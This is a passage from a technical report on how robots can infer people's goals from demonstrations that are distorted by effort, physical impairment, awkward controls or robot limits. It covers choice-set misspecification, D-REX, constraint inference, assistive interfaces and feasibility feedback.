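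A designer could instead measure the bias by showing people identical clips and counting how often they press each button. The measurement should use the same kind of question as the real task, because Assarioti and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's bias in judging dots and their bias in judging stripes.

These effects matter mainly when a decision is close. A 4% shift in the balance point hardly matters when half the dots are moving the same way, and a slightly distant button is unlikely to make someone approve of a robot that has just broken a plate. None of these experiments asked people to evaluate a robot. The free choices in Marcos's study come closest to a stated preference, and in those the easier target gained 8 percentage points.

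### Speed as evidence of value

Effort, which this report has so far treated as something to subtract from the data, is also evidence of what people want. *Movement Vigor as a Reflection of Subjective Economic Utility* (Shadmehr, Reppert and colleagues, 2019) reviews evidence that people and other animals move faster towards things they value more. It defines *vigour* as the reciprocal of the sum of reaction time and movement time, adjusted for distance. In the experiments it reviews, people reached faster for their favourite candy bar, and monkeys moved their eyes faster towards a target that earned them juice.

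Movements that take more effort start later and are slower. People take longer to start a reach when the target is further away, and both people and horses walk more slowly uphill or with a load.

Shadmehr and colleagues explain both patterns by supposing that animals try to maximise their *capture rate*, which is the rewards they gain minus the effort they spend, divided by the time taken. In a simple version, a person repeatedly reaches for something worth G. A reach that lasts T seconds costs k/T in effort, where k depends on the person's body, so the capture rate is

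$$\frac{G - k/T}{T}$$

This is highest when T = 2k/G. A woman whose k is 0.25 should take 0.5 seconds to reach for a candy bar worth 1 to her and 0.4 seconds for one worth 1.25. An older man whose k is 0.4 should take 0.8 and 0.64 seconds for bars worth the same amounts to him. An observer who used the woman's k for the man would conclude that the bar worth 1 to him was worth only 0.63.

In this model, the observer can infer only the ratio of value to effort from a person's speed. But if the observer compares the same person's reaches for two objects in the same place, k cancels out. The woman and the man each take 20% less time to reach for the better bar, so the observer can correctly infer that each values it 25% more than the other bar.

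Evidence suggests that older people move slowly at least partly because moving takes them more energy. In *Effort cost of reaching prompts vigor reduction in older adults*, Summerside, Courter and colleagues measured energy use and found that older adults used more than young adults to reach at the same speed. Both groups started moving sooner when the reward was larger, so an observer who took the older adults' slowness for indifference would have missed their interest in the reward.

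Real movements are noisier than the formula implies. In *Saccade vigor partly reflects the subjective economic value of the visual stimulus*, Yoon, Jaleel and colleagues (2019) found that the vigour of people's eye movements towards images predicted which images they would choose, but with only about 60% accuracy.

Korbisch and Ahmed (2026), in *Rapid dopaminergic signatures in movement*, studied reaches to four targets that gave a reward 0%, 33%, 66% or 100% of the time. In one experiment, they didn't tell people the odds. At first people's reaching speed was unrelated to the odds, but by the end of the learning period they reached faster for the targets that rewarded them more often. When they later had to choose between targets, they tended to pick those they had reached for faster, though the correlation was weak.

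People reached faster in directions where the arm had less inertia, and they were also more likely to choose the target with the larger reward when it lay in an easier direction. Effort can distort speed and choices in the same way, so an observer can't use speed as an independent check on choices.

A comparison within a single reach avoids some of this problem. As soon as people touched the target, Korbisch and Ahmed told them whether they had won, before the hand returned to the start. About 212 milliseconds later, the returning hand moved relatively faster if the result was better than expected and slower if it was worse. The distance and the arm were the same in both cases, so the difference reflected the person's response to the result.

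Making one movement harder can also slow another. In *Effort cost of harvest affects decisions and movement vigor of marmosets*, researchers made licking harder by moving a food tube further from the animals' mouths. The marmosets slowed both their licks and their eye movements, although moving their eyes was no harder. An observer whose body model assigned a separate cost to each movement would mistake the slower eye movements for a loss of interest in what the animals were looking at.

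People don't always move faster toward things they value more. Shadmehr and colleagues note that the link doesn't hold when moving slowly earns a larger reward, as it would for someone carrying a full cup. Someone who snatches a hand away from a hot pan moves fast to get away from the pan, and may not care where the hand ends up.

An observer could avoid all these mistakes by removing everything the body might have influenced, at the risk of losing evidence of what the person wants. Stretching every reach to the same duration, for example, removes the effects of age and fatigue, but it also makes a reach for a favourite candy bar look the same as any other.

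Choices lose information in the same way. Suppose an observer thinks the person with the sore shoulder is equally likely to prefer the top-shelf mug or the counter mug, in either case by 0.5. With beta = 2, an observer who leaves out effort becomes 73% confident that the person prefers whichever mug they take. An observer who knows to subtract 0.7 for the extra effort of reaching up becomes 83% confident that the person prefers the top-shelf mug if they take it, but only 60% confident that they prefer the counter mug if they take that one.

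## When the demonstrator cannot do what they want

Effort makes a movement less attractive, but there are some movements a demonstrator can't make at all. Someone who can't straighten an elbow will never show a robot a straight-armed reach, however much they want one. An observer unaware of this limit can mistake the best the person can do for exactly what they want.

The user with the coffee cup is in this position. Suppose again that the user can spill either three quarters of the coffee or all of it, and shows the robot three quarters. The robot still starts with equal probabilities for "upright" and "spill", but beta is now 5 instead of 2. The robot's conclusion depends on which actions it assumes were available to the user.

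| Amounts the robot thinks the user could have spilled | Probability that the user wants the cup upright |
|---|---|
| 75% or 100% (correct) | 78% |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% | 8% |
| 0, 25, 50 or 75% | 2% |
| only 75% | 50% |

As before, the robot favours the wrong goal when it thinks the user could have spilled less.

### Which mistakes about ability do the most harm

In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan classify these mistakes with a letter and a number. The letter depends on which option is best under the true reward, among both the person's real options and those the robot assumes they have. It is A if the person can take that option, and B if the robot wrongly assumes they can. The number is 1 if the robot leaves out some of the person's options, 2 if it adds options the person lacks, and 3 if it does both. B1 can't occur, because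 B requires the robot to add an option.

They simulated each class on four grids with patches of lava. The simulated person showed the best route in their choice set, and the robot inferred how much the person minded lava and how much they minded taking time. The table gives the average regret, which here means the true reward the robot lost by using the wrong choice set instead of the right one. A negative number means the mistake helped.

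| Class | Can the person do the best thing? | What the robot gets wrong | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Yes | leaves out some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| A2 | Yes | adds options the person lacks | −0.04 |
| A3 | Yes | does both | −0.001 |
| B2 | No | adds options the person lacks | 0.23 |
| B3 | No | does both | 2.06 |

Each average covers only 24 cases, and the median regret was zero in every class, so a few bad cases account for most of the harm. The worst B3 case had a regret of 24.7.

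The A1 and A2 results mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove that such mistakes cancel out under certain conditions. Suppose two people have different choice sets but would give the same demonstration. If the robot mistakes the first person's set for the second's, it loses exactly as much as it would gain from the reverse mistake. If both mistakes are equally common, the average loss is zero.

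Bodily limits don't meet these conditions. A user who can hold a cup level and a user who can't will give different demonstrations. Robots also tend to err in one direction, because most methods assume people can demonstrate anything the robot can do.

The coffee example belongs to class B2 when the robot adds the three smaller spills to its set of options. It becomes B3 if the robot also leaves out the option of spilling everything. The demonstration is then the worst option in the set, so the robot's belief shifts as far as it can from the truth, and the probability it assigns to "upright" falls to 2%.

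### Overestimating and underestimating ability

A robot will rarely know a person's choice set exactly, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer to guess a set that is too large or too small. Their proofs assume that the person always shows the best trajectory they can, that this trajectory is in the robot's set, and that no two trajectories tie for best. Under these assumptions, a demonstration reduces a candidate reward's probability to zero unless the demonstration is the best trajectory in the robot's set according to that reward.

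Suppose the robot also considers a third goal, spilling exactly three quarters. If it uses the correct choice set, "upright" and "exactly three quarters" both remain possible. If it instead assumes the demonstrator could have spilled any amount, it rules out "upright" because spilling nothing would have been better, and "spill" because spilling everything would have been better. Only "exactly three quarters" remains, so the robot becomes certain of a wrong goal. Further demonstrations can't correct it, because the true goal already has a probability of zero.

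Underestimating the person's ability can't eliminate the true goal in this way, because a trajectory that is the best of everything the person can do is also the best of any smaller set that includes it. In the worst case, the robot assumes the person had no alternative. Every goal is then consistent with what the person did, so the robot learns nothing about which goal they have.

The same reasoning applies to confidence. Adding trajectories to the robot's set can only rule out more goals. So if the goals start out equally likely, a robot that overestimates the demonstrator's ability is at least as confident as it should be, and one that underestimates it is at most that confident.

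These guarantees depend on the person never making a mistake. Suppose a skilled user can spill any amount and wants to spill everything. With beta = 5, this user still spills only 75% on about one attempt in five. After such an attempt, a robot whose model includes only 75% and 100% as options will assign "upright" a probability of 78%, when the correct figure is 8%. More demonstrations would usually correct this error, since the user spills everything 71% of the time.

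Freedman and colleagues found the opposite pattern for confidence in their simulations, where the robot used a finite beta. Robots in class A1, which underestimated the person, tended to be overconfident, and those in class A2 tended to be underconfident.

For example, suppose a user can spill 0, 5, 10 or 100% of the coffee, and spills none. The odds in favour of "upright" as the user's goal are only 64 to 1, because a user with that goal might easily have spilled 5 or 10% instead. If the robot ignores those two possibilities, the odds rise to 148 to 1.

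The two papers also give opposite advice. Jonnavittula and Losey recommend erring towards a small set of options, while Freedman and colleagues suggest a large one, mainly because it makes the disastrous B3 errors less likely. The coffee example suggests that which options the robot includes matters more than how many. Adding the 100% spill to the worst set raises the probability of "upright" from 2% to 8%, and then removing the three smaller spills raises it to 78%. If the person may have a physical limit, the robot should therefore include options worse than what they did and be cautious about including better ones.

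### Making worse alternatives by adding noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) introduced a way for a robot to generate its own worse alternatives to the demonstrations. The paper lists physical limitations and impairments among the reasons demonstrations fall short.

Their method, D-REX, first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations. It then runs this policy many times, replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that more random actions make the result worse, so it trains a reward function to score runs with fewer of them higher. It then trains a new policy to maximise that reward. In the coffee example, random joystick movements would spill more coffee, so the learned reward would fall as the spill grew. A robot maximising that reward could do better than the demonstrations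 and hold the cup level.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX on two simulated robots and seven Atari games. In the best of three training runs, it beat the best demonstration on every task except Pong, where it did worse. The hopping robot scored 77% more than its best demonstration. The demonstrators were partly trained computer programs, so their shortcomings came from too little training rather than physical limits.

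D-REX treats whatever becomes more common with noise as unwanted, which can be a mistake when noise produces actions the demonstrator can't perform. Suppose a man who can't raise his arm above his shoulder shows a robot how to wipe a cupboard, and wipes only the lower doors. When the robot adds random actions, its arm will sometimes reach the upper doors. D-REX could then learn that the man wants the upper doors left alone. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes the broader criticism that more noise may not always mean worse performance in complex tasks.

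### Noisier, sparser and steadier alternatives

A robot that waits for users to reveal their own choice sets may wait a long time, because people who are trying to teach a task rarely show their worst attempts. Jonnavittula and Losey consider a user who can either tilt a cup, for a reward of 1, or turn it over, for a reward of 0. With beta = 5, the chance of seeing the cup turned over even once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

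Their algorithm instead starts with the user's demonstrations and adds alternatives that the user could probably have produced with less skill or attention. It generates three kinds:

- *Noisier* alternatives bend the demonstrated path at random, as if the user had made small slips with the joystick.
- *Sparser* alternatives follow roughly the same path with less joystick input, as if the user had paid less attention.
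- *Steadier* alternatives also stay near the path but change the input as little as possible, because rapid switching between commands is difficult.

For the sparser kind, the algorithm looks for the sequence of joystick inputs U that minimises

$$\lVert \xi - g(U) \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert U \rVert_1^2$$

Here ξ is the demonstration, g(U) is the trajectory that the inputs produce, and λ sets how much the algorithm favours less input over staying close to the demonstration. For the steadier kind, the algorithm replaces the second term with a penalty on changes between successive inputs. The robot then applies Bayes' rule as before, with the demonstrations and their alternatives as the choice set.

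If the alternatives to a 75% spill are spills of 80% and 90%, the probability of "upright" is 66%. Noise alone may not raise the probability. If random slips reduce the spill as often as they increase it, giving alternatives of 65% and 85%, the probability stays at 50%. The sparser and steadier alternatives help when holding the cup as level as possible takes many small corrections, because they leave out those corrections and so spill more.

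Even good alternatives can't separate every pair of goals. With alternatives that spill 80% and 90% of the coffee, the demonstration is equally likely whether the person wants to keep the cup upright or to spill exactly three quarters. If those two goals and "spill" start out equally likely, the first two end up at 40% each. The robot would need some other reason to prefer "upright", such as knowing that few people want to spill their coffee.

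The algorithm can also infer a preference that the user doesn't have, because it always compares demonstrations with clumsier versions of them. Suppose a user doesn't care how much coffee spills, and gives ten demonstrations that spill between 75% and 90% of it, spread evenly over that range. For each one, the robot adds alternatives that spill 5 and 10 percentage points more. It will then calculate odds of about 7 to 1 that the user wants the cup upright rather than being indifferent.

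Economists face a similar problem when they infer shoppers' preferences from their choices without knowing which products each shopper considered. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) explains that this inference fails, and that economists most often respond by assuming everyone chose from the same known set.

*A Survey of Preference Estimation with Unobserved Choice Set Heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria) describes two other approaches. One averages over the sets of options a person might have had. The other uses a smaller set built from the person's past choices, since those options must have been available to them. Underestimating a demonstrator's ability resembles the second approach.

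Estimating from a smaller set can still give wrong answers. In a correction to their survey, Crawford and colleagues (2022) report that their original method was inconsistent, meaning its estimates could stay wrong however much data it had. They fixed it by requiring the smaller set to be symmetric, which means roughly that the researcher would have built the same set whichever of its members the person had chosen. The robot's alternatives aren't symmetric, because it adds a 90% spill after a 75% spill but would not add a 75% spill after a 90% one.

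### The user study

Jonnavittula and Losey first tested the algorithm on simulated people with various limits, such as slow reactions or the ability to steer only one of three cars at a time. A standard method that treats people as able to demonstrate anything gave overconfident estimates of what they wanted, while the new algorithm gave cautious ones.

They then recruited ten students, who used a two-axis joystick to teach a robot arm with seven joints. Each student gave three to five demonstrations of each of three tasks, and the researchers made each task difficult in a different way:

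- In the first task, the arm had to rotate around an obstacle to drop rubbish in a bin, but the students could control only the position of its hand.
- In the second, they had to stack a marker precisely while the computer added noise to the arm's motion.
- In the third, they carried a cup of coffee, but moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup.

The researchers knew the true reward for each task, so they could measure how far each method's estimate was from it. The standard method learned to reproduce the flawed demonstrations. A modified version of D-REX, which considered only noisier alternatives, also did worse than the full algorithm. The students rated the full algorithm significantly higher than both.

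The study shows that the algorithm can recover a goal that nobody demonstrated, but the difficulties came from the controls rather than the students' bodies. Every student faced the same difficulty in a given task, whereas impairments differ from person to person and may change as someone tires. The noise added in the second task also resembled the error that the noisier alternatives represent. Jonnavittula and Losey acknowledge that designers must tune how the algorithm generates alternatives and the best settings may depend on the task. A designer who doesn't know the user's goal has no obvious way to check the tuning.

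In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) have the robot learn a policy directly, without inferring a reward. Their method assumes that people may have meant an action slightly different from the one they showed, and searches for a simple, consistent policy that stays within a set distance of the demonstrated actions. Twenty students used a joystick to teach a robot arm to play air hockey, and the robot hit the puck more often with this method than with three others.

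This works well for scattered errors, such as hitting the puck to the left on one attempt and to the right on the next. It should help less when a limit causes the same error every time, because a user who tilts the cup the same way in every demonstration is already showing a simple and consistent policy. A larger distance would let the robot depart further from the demonstrations, but Sagheb and Losey found that too large a distance makes it miss important details of the task.

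### Inferring the limit when the goal is known

In constraint inference, the observer instead takes the reward as known and looks for hidden limits that would explain why the person didn't do better. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a model of what someone with the known reward would do if nothing restricted them. It then looks for the constraint that rules out as much of this expected behaviour as possible without ruling out anything the person actually did.

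If the robot knows that the user wants the cup upright and assumes the user could have spilled any amount, it expects a spill of 0, 25 or 50% on 98% of attempts. A constraint that rules out all three raises the probability of the demonstration from 1.7% to 78%, so the demonstration is strong evidence that the user can't hold the cup any straighter.

Ruling out the 100% spill as well would raise the probability to 100%. If the observer can assume any constraint, the best-fitting explanation is always that the person could do only what they did. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by adding one simple constraint at a time and stopping when the next constraint improves the fit too little.

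The method was tested on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The reward was learned from walks across the empty floor, and the walks around the obstacle were then used to infer where people couldn't step. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three squares that weren't part of it. A therapist could in principle use the same design to study an injury, learning a patient's goals from recordings made before the injury and the new limits from recordings made afterwards.

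The method requires that people never violate a constraint, but many bodily limits aren't that strict. A woman with a stiff shoulder may reach the top shelf on a good day, and a single such reach would rule out the constraint. The method also doesn't distinguish between what people can't do and what they aren't allowed to do. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that stays below a certain speed because of the law and below a certain acceleration because of its engine. The two limits look the same in the data, but a robot with a stronger engine should ignore only the acceleration limit.

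*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on this problem. Much of that research concerns obstacles and forbidden areas, but some researchers have applied the idea to the limits of the body.

In *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021) adapted Scobee and Sastry's method to continuous movement. They hope it could help find the cause of low back pain by showing which joint positions a patient avoids when standing up from a chair. They tested it only on simulated pendulums, including one that changes length and serves as a simple model of a person standing up. After five simulated movements, the two constraints that the method ranked highest closely matched the true one.

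Stocking and colleagues also use Bayes' rule to calculate how sure an observer should be that a limit exists. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of being unable to bend a hip past a certain angle, and that people without this limit bend past it in one movement out of five. If the patient doesn't bend past it in ten movements, the probability of a limit rises to 51%, and after twenty it is 91%. The calculation assumes the patient is trying to do the same thing as everyone else, but someone who prefers to stand up slowly with a straight back could produce the same result.

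In *Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task*, Menner, Worsnop and Zeilinger (2018) infer the limits and the cost function together. They treat the most extreme values in the recording as possible limits, then keep only those whose absence would have changed the movement.

The first experiment used a simulated pendulum with a motor that could produce at most 5 newton metres of torque. When the method ignored this limit, it inferred the wrong costs from the part of the movement in which the motor was at full torque, but nearly the right costs from the later part, in which the motor was below its limit. An observer may therefore learn more about a weak person's goals from movements that don't require their full strength.

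Menner and colleagues then recorded three people moving one end of a jointed object while a robot moved the other. A model with constraints on shoulder movement predicted each person's movements with little error. That result supports using the model to predict movement, but it doesn't show that the constraints are physical limits, because people might also keep their shoulders within a narrow range out of habit or for comfort.

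Other people's behaviour can also reveal a demonstrator's limits. In *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated pairs of robots carrying an object together, where one had a hidden fault, such as a joint that could move only slowly. A third robot knew the goal and watched both, because the healthy robot's efforts to compensate gave clues to the other's fault. Watching both helped the third robot infer the fault much more accurately and work with the faulty robot on a new task. Similarly, an observer in a home might learn about a disabled person's limits by noticing when a carer steps in.

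### Evidence from disabled users

Most of this research is meant to help disabled people, but few of them have taken part in it. Nanavati, Srinivasa and colleagues (2024) report in *Multiple Ways of Working with Users to Develop Physically Assistive Robots* that nearly half of user studies in the field include no participants with the relevant disabilities. They attribute this to difficulties with recruitment and transport, and to small samples. *SARI* (2022), which describes a robot arm that learns to help with repeated tasks, includes two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot with one disabled adult.

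Larger studies are possible. In *Evaluating Customization of Remote Tele-operation Interfaces for Assistive Robots* (2023), ten people with motor impairments controlled a robot remotely, and all completed three tasks. Researchers could use such a setup to test goal inference by asking participants what they were trying to do and comparing their answers with the inferred reward. Such a study should include goals that participants can't demonstrate, since those are the cases where the methods give different results.

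A robot can also ask people what they want instead of relying on demonstrations. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) did this with ten adults who had severe physical impairments, using a language model to interpret what they said about a robot that brought them items in a kitchen. The study covered how fast the robot should move, how close it should come and how often it should notify them. Someone who can't hold a cup level can still ask the robot to keep it level, though some preferences, such as exactly how to hold a spoon, are harder to put into words.

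## Limits that come from the controls and from the robot

An able-bodied person can also give a misleading demonstration if the controls are awkward or the robot moves differently from a human arm. Suppose a woman is teaching a robot arm to set a cup down near the edge of a table. The table below lists four things that could distort her demonstration.

| Cause | What happens | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
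| The device garbles her commands | She signals "stop", but the device registers "forward" and the cup ends up in the middle of the table | The observer infers that she wanted it in the middle |
| She misjudges how the arm responds | She expects the arm to stop at once, but it coasts to the middle | The observer infers that she wanted it in the middle |
| The arm is awkward to guide by hand | She lowers the cup gradually instead of straight down | The observer infers that she doesn't mind how high the cup travels |
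| The robot can do less than she can | She sets the cup down with her own hand, faster than the robot can move | The robot tries to copy her and fails |

The control device can garble a command and register something the demonstrator didn't mean to send. She can also send the command she intended but misjudge how the arm will respond. Both errors can leave the cup in the same place, but they need different corrections.

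### Commands that the device garbles

A sip-and-puff device, which people operate by breathing through a straw, is often the only control that someone with a severe motor impairment can use. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, studied one with four commands: hard and soft sips, and hard and soft puffs. Two commands moved a simulated robot forwards or backwards along one axis, and the other two switched axes. Mistakes are common because breath is hard to regulate, people get tired, and saliva collects in the straw.

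Their model separates the action a that the user wants from the robot, the physical command φᵢ that the user intends to give, and the command φₘ that the device measures:

$$P(a \mid \phi_m) \propto P(a) \sum_{\phi_i} P(\phi_m \mid \phi_i)\, P(\phi_i \mid a)$$

P(φᵢ | a) accounts for users who forget which command does what, and P(φₘ | φᵢ) accounts for breaths that differ from what the user intended. P(a) is how likely the user is to want each action at that point in the task.

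Suppose a soft puff moves the robot forward, a hard puff switches axis, and the user never confuses them. The device registers 30% of the user's hard puffs as soft and 10% of their soft puffs as hard. If both actions are equally likely beforehand and the device registers a soft puff, there is a 75% chance that the user meant to move forward. If the robot has reached a corner, where the user wants to switch axis nine times out of ten, the chance falls to 25%. An observer who trusted the device would conclude that the user wanted to go past the corner.

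Gopinath and colleagues measured both kinds of error for each participant. To find out how often participants confused the commands, the researchers showed them a picture of an action and asked for the matching command. To measure garbling, they displayed the name of a command, such as "Soft Puff", and recorded what the device registered.

Ten people then steered the simulated robot along set paths. When the system was confident that a command was unintended, it either blocked the command or replaced it with the one it had inferred. People finished fastest and succeeded most often with replacement, and strongly preferred it. Blocking made them slower than they were without help, perhaps because they had to stop and work out the right command. Without help, they sometimes switched axis three times as often as necessary.

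The system was given the path each person was supposed to follow, so the study doesn't show that the model can recover an unknown goal. The model's assumptions about the path would also work against a user who left it deliberately, because the system could treat the departure as a slip.

Some of the difficulty with the sip-and-puff device came from its command scheme rather than from users' breathing. In a pilot study, Gopinath and colleagues applied the same scheme to a joystick and a head-operated control. People performed worse with both than they had with the usual schemes, and the differences between the devices shrank. An observer therefore needs a separate model for each combination of person and controls.

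### False beliefs about the controls

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) simulates a user who steers a dot to a target with arrow keys. The keys change the dot's acceleration, but the user acts as if they set its speed directly, so the dot swings back and forth around the target or leaves the screen. An observer who assumed that the user understood the keys would have to treat the overshooting as intentional.

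Reddy and colleagues instead assume that people choose well according to what they believe about the controls. Their model is a step-by-step version of the Boltzmann-rational model, in which a person in state s picks action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde{T}(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[ R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

T̃ is the transition function the person believes is correct, R is the immediate reward, V is the value of continuing from the next state s′, and γ discounts future rewards. Standard IRL uses the real transition function in place of T̃.

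The method estimates T̃ from people's actions on tasks whose rewards are already known. A single task isn't enough, because a belief that every key leads straight to the target could explain any behaviour. Tasks with different targets rule this out, since the same key can't lead straight to all of them.

In the user study, twelve people played Lunar Lander, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, apparently because they underestimated gravity. The method explained their play better by assuming they believed the game ran more slowly than it did. To help them, a program used this model of their beliefs to work out where the player expected each key press to send the spacecraft. It then chose the action that came closest to that result in the real game.

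With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant.

The program helped each player using a model fitted to earlier players. Models fitted afterwards to each player's own data were the same, so these players seem to have shared a misconception. A designer might therefore be able to correct for it without testing every new user, but couldn't do that for a tremor.

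The study can't confirm what players believed, because someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran more slowly than it does. The distinction matters if a robot keeps using the same model of a person for months, because practice may correct a false belief without making the person's reactions much faster.

Reddy and colleagues tested reward inference only on simulated users, who moved around a grid with scrambled buttons, so that "left" might move them down. Standard IRL failed to learn what these users wanted unless it was given their beliefs about what the buttons did, which Reddy's method had learned from tasks with known rewards. Another method, which estimated beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first. A household robot might therefore need to watch its user do a few tasks with obvious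 goals before inferring an unknown one.

### Moving a robot by hand

A demonstrator can avoid joysticks and straws by taking hold of the robot's arm and guiding it. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) had twelve people guide an arm holding a cup of coffee from a shelf, past a laptop, to just above a table. The robot estimated how much each person cared about moving efficiently, staying close to the table and staying away from the laptop. It also estimated beta, a measure of how well any of these goals explained the demonstration.

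When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations made the goal clear. Keeping the robot's hand close to the table was harder to demonstrate. The robot scored this goal by adding up the hand's distance from the table at every point on the path. The best path therefore went straight down and then stayed just above the surface, but most people lowered the hand gradually.

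If the shelf is 60 cm above the table, a steady descent keeps the hand at an average height of 30 cm, while a path that comes down in the first fifth of the movement averages only 6 cm. The gradual descents therefore looked like poor attempts to stay close to the table. One demonstration left the robot with several plausible combinations of goals, but all twelve together pointed clearly to the table.

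Bobu and colleagues suggest that people lowered the hand gradually because this made the movement smoother and more natural, so physical difficulty may not be the whole explanation. If people wanted a smooth movement as well as a low one, a robot that dropped straight to the table would score well on its own formula but disappoint them.

The extra demonstrations helped partly because the robot had no candidate goal that rewarded a gradual descent. Such a goal would have fitted the demonstrations better than the goal of staying close to the table, and more demonstrations would have added to the evidence for it.

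More demonstrations also helped the robot detect when the demonstrator's goal wasn't among its candidates. When people tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not a candidate goal, the robot's estimate of beta was low for every candidate, and using all twelve demonstrations made that estimate more certain. But from a different starting position, some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred the wrong goal from one of them.

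People can also push a robot to correct it while it works, and they often change more than they mean to. To decide whether a push was a meaningful correction, Bobu and colleagues compare it with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on everything the robot knows about:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{k}{2\lambda\left(\lVert u \rVert^2 - \lVert u^* \rVert^2\right)}$$

Here u is the actual push, u* is the smallest push that would have been enough, k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push, and λ is the penalty on effort. Suppose 6 newtons straight down would have been just enough to lower the cup. If someone pushes with 7 newtons, the difference between the squares of the two forces is 13. If they push with 10 newtons at an angle, it is 64, so the estimate of beta is about a fifth as large and the robot learns less from the push.

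In a study with twelve people, this method reduced errors when people corrected something the robot's model didn't include, and made no significant difference otherwise. But it could work badly for someone with a weak shoulder, who may be able to push only at an angle. The robot would treat their corrections as unclear and learn less from them, even though they took more effort to make.

### Motions the robot can't make

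Researchers increasingly collect demonstrations without a robot. A person performs the task while holding a gripper like the robot's, and sensors record the gripper's movements. The person can now do more than the robot, which reverses the problem of a limited demonstrator. The recording may show exactly what the person wants, but the robot may be unable to reproduce the motion.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FeasibleCap*, attached a phone to a handheld gripper to warn people when the robot couldn't copy their movements. The phone checks 60 times a second whether the robot could reach the gripper's position, keep up with its speed and avoid hitting itself. It displays a ghostly image of the robot's arm. If any check fails, the image turns red and the phone vibrates.

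In ten demonstrations of putting a block in a bin, recorded without warnings, the robot could not have matched the person in an average of 83% of the frames. With warnings, the average fell to 14%. The robot still completed the task when it replayed eight of the ten demonstrations recorded without warnings, compared with all ten recorded with them. The share of impossible frames therefore overstates the practical problem, since the robot could evidently miss parts of the movement and still get the block into the bin.

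The warnings helped more when people tossed the block. The robot succeeded with two of ten unguided demonstrations and six of ten guided ones. The remaining failures came from the flick of the wrist at release, which was over before anyone could react to a warning.

Other systems have shown larger gains. Yin and colleagues cite ARMADA, which displays a virtual robot through a headset. Replays reportedly succeeded 71.1% of the time with this feedback and 1.3% without it. In *Feasibility-aware Imitation Learning from Observation with Multimodal Feedback* (Takahashi, Sasaki and Matsubara, 2026), fifteen people demonstrated how to insert a peg. Policies trained on their unguided demonstrations never succeeded. The success rate was 66% when the handle vibrated during impossible movements, 78% when people saw a colour-coded plot afterwards, and 90% with both.

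The warnings don't account for all of that improvement. The policies trained on guided demonstrations also used a learning method that ignored movements the robot couldn't make, and everyone gave their unguided demonstrations first, so they had more practice by the time they received warnings. The warnings also had a drawback in a second task, tracing a circle, where people who received only vibrations reported significantly more effort and frustration.

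Warnings help a robot that copies movements, but they can mislead one that infers goals. If a man slows down because the handle is vibrating, a robot that doesn't account for the vibration may infer that he prefers to move slowly. The robot should therefore assume that he was choosing only among movements that wouldn't have set off a warning. FeasibleCap makes this possible by storing the result of its checks with each frame.

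Another approach lets people move freely and adapts the recording afterwards. Chang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Wrist-Target Construction and Joint-Angle Limits*, transferred human arm movements to a humanoid robot. Copying the directions of the upper arm and forearm pushed a joint to its limit in 10 of 20 forward reaches. Keeping the direction of the reach but rescaling its length avoided this in all 20.

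Rescaling also changes where the wrists end up and how far apart the hands are. This may not matter if the robot is waving, but it does if the robot is picking up a brick or holding a plank at both ends. Adapting a movement safely requires knowing which parts of it serve the goal.

### Running skills faster than people showed them

Policies cloned from remote operators inherit the operators' slow pace, which Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) attribute to the limits of teleoperation in *DemoSpeedup*. They found that even operators with more than 100 hours of experience struggled to work as fluently as with their own hands. They blame blocked views, the lack of touch, delays in the equipment and the difference in shape between human and robot arms.

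Simply running a policy faster causes failures. In eleven simulated tasks, taking every second action from one kind of cloned policy cut its average success rate from 77% to 69%. DemoSpeedup speeds up the recordings before training, some parts more than others. It trains a policy on the original recordings, samples many actions from it at each moment, and measures how much they vary. People tend to grasp an object much the same way each time but cross open space in many ways, so the method speeds up the recordings more where the actions vary more. Policies trained on the sped-up recordings ran 2.1 times as fast and succeeded 82% of the time.

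*SAIL* (Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) speeds up the policy as it runs, and slows it down when the path is complex or the gripper is about to open or close. It finished tasks up to 4 times as fast as the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times as fast on real robots. The largest real-world speedup was in wiping a board, but SAIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts there, while a simpler sped-up policy succeeded in nine. Arachchige and colleagues suspect that the controller couldn't adjust to sustained contact at the higher speed. In a simulated task, the fast-moving robot sometimes accidentally threw a can out of the workspace.

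These failures show that the demonstrated pace can be right for the task even if the operator was slow for other reasons. A robot may need to wipe slowly because of how the cloth and board interact, however good the controls are.

### When slowness is part of the goal

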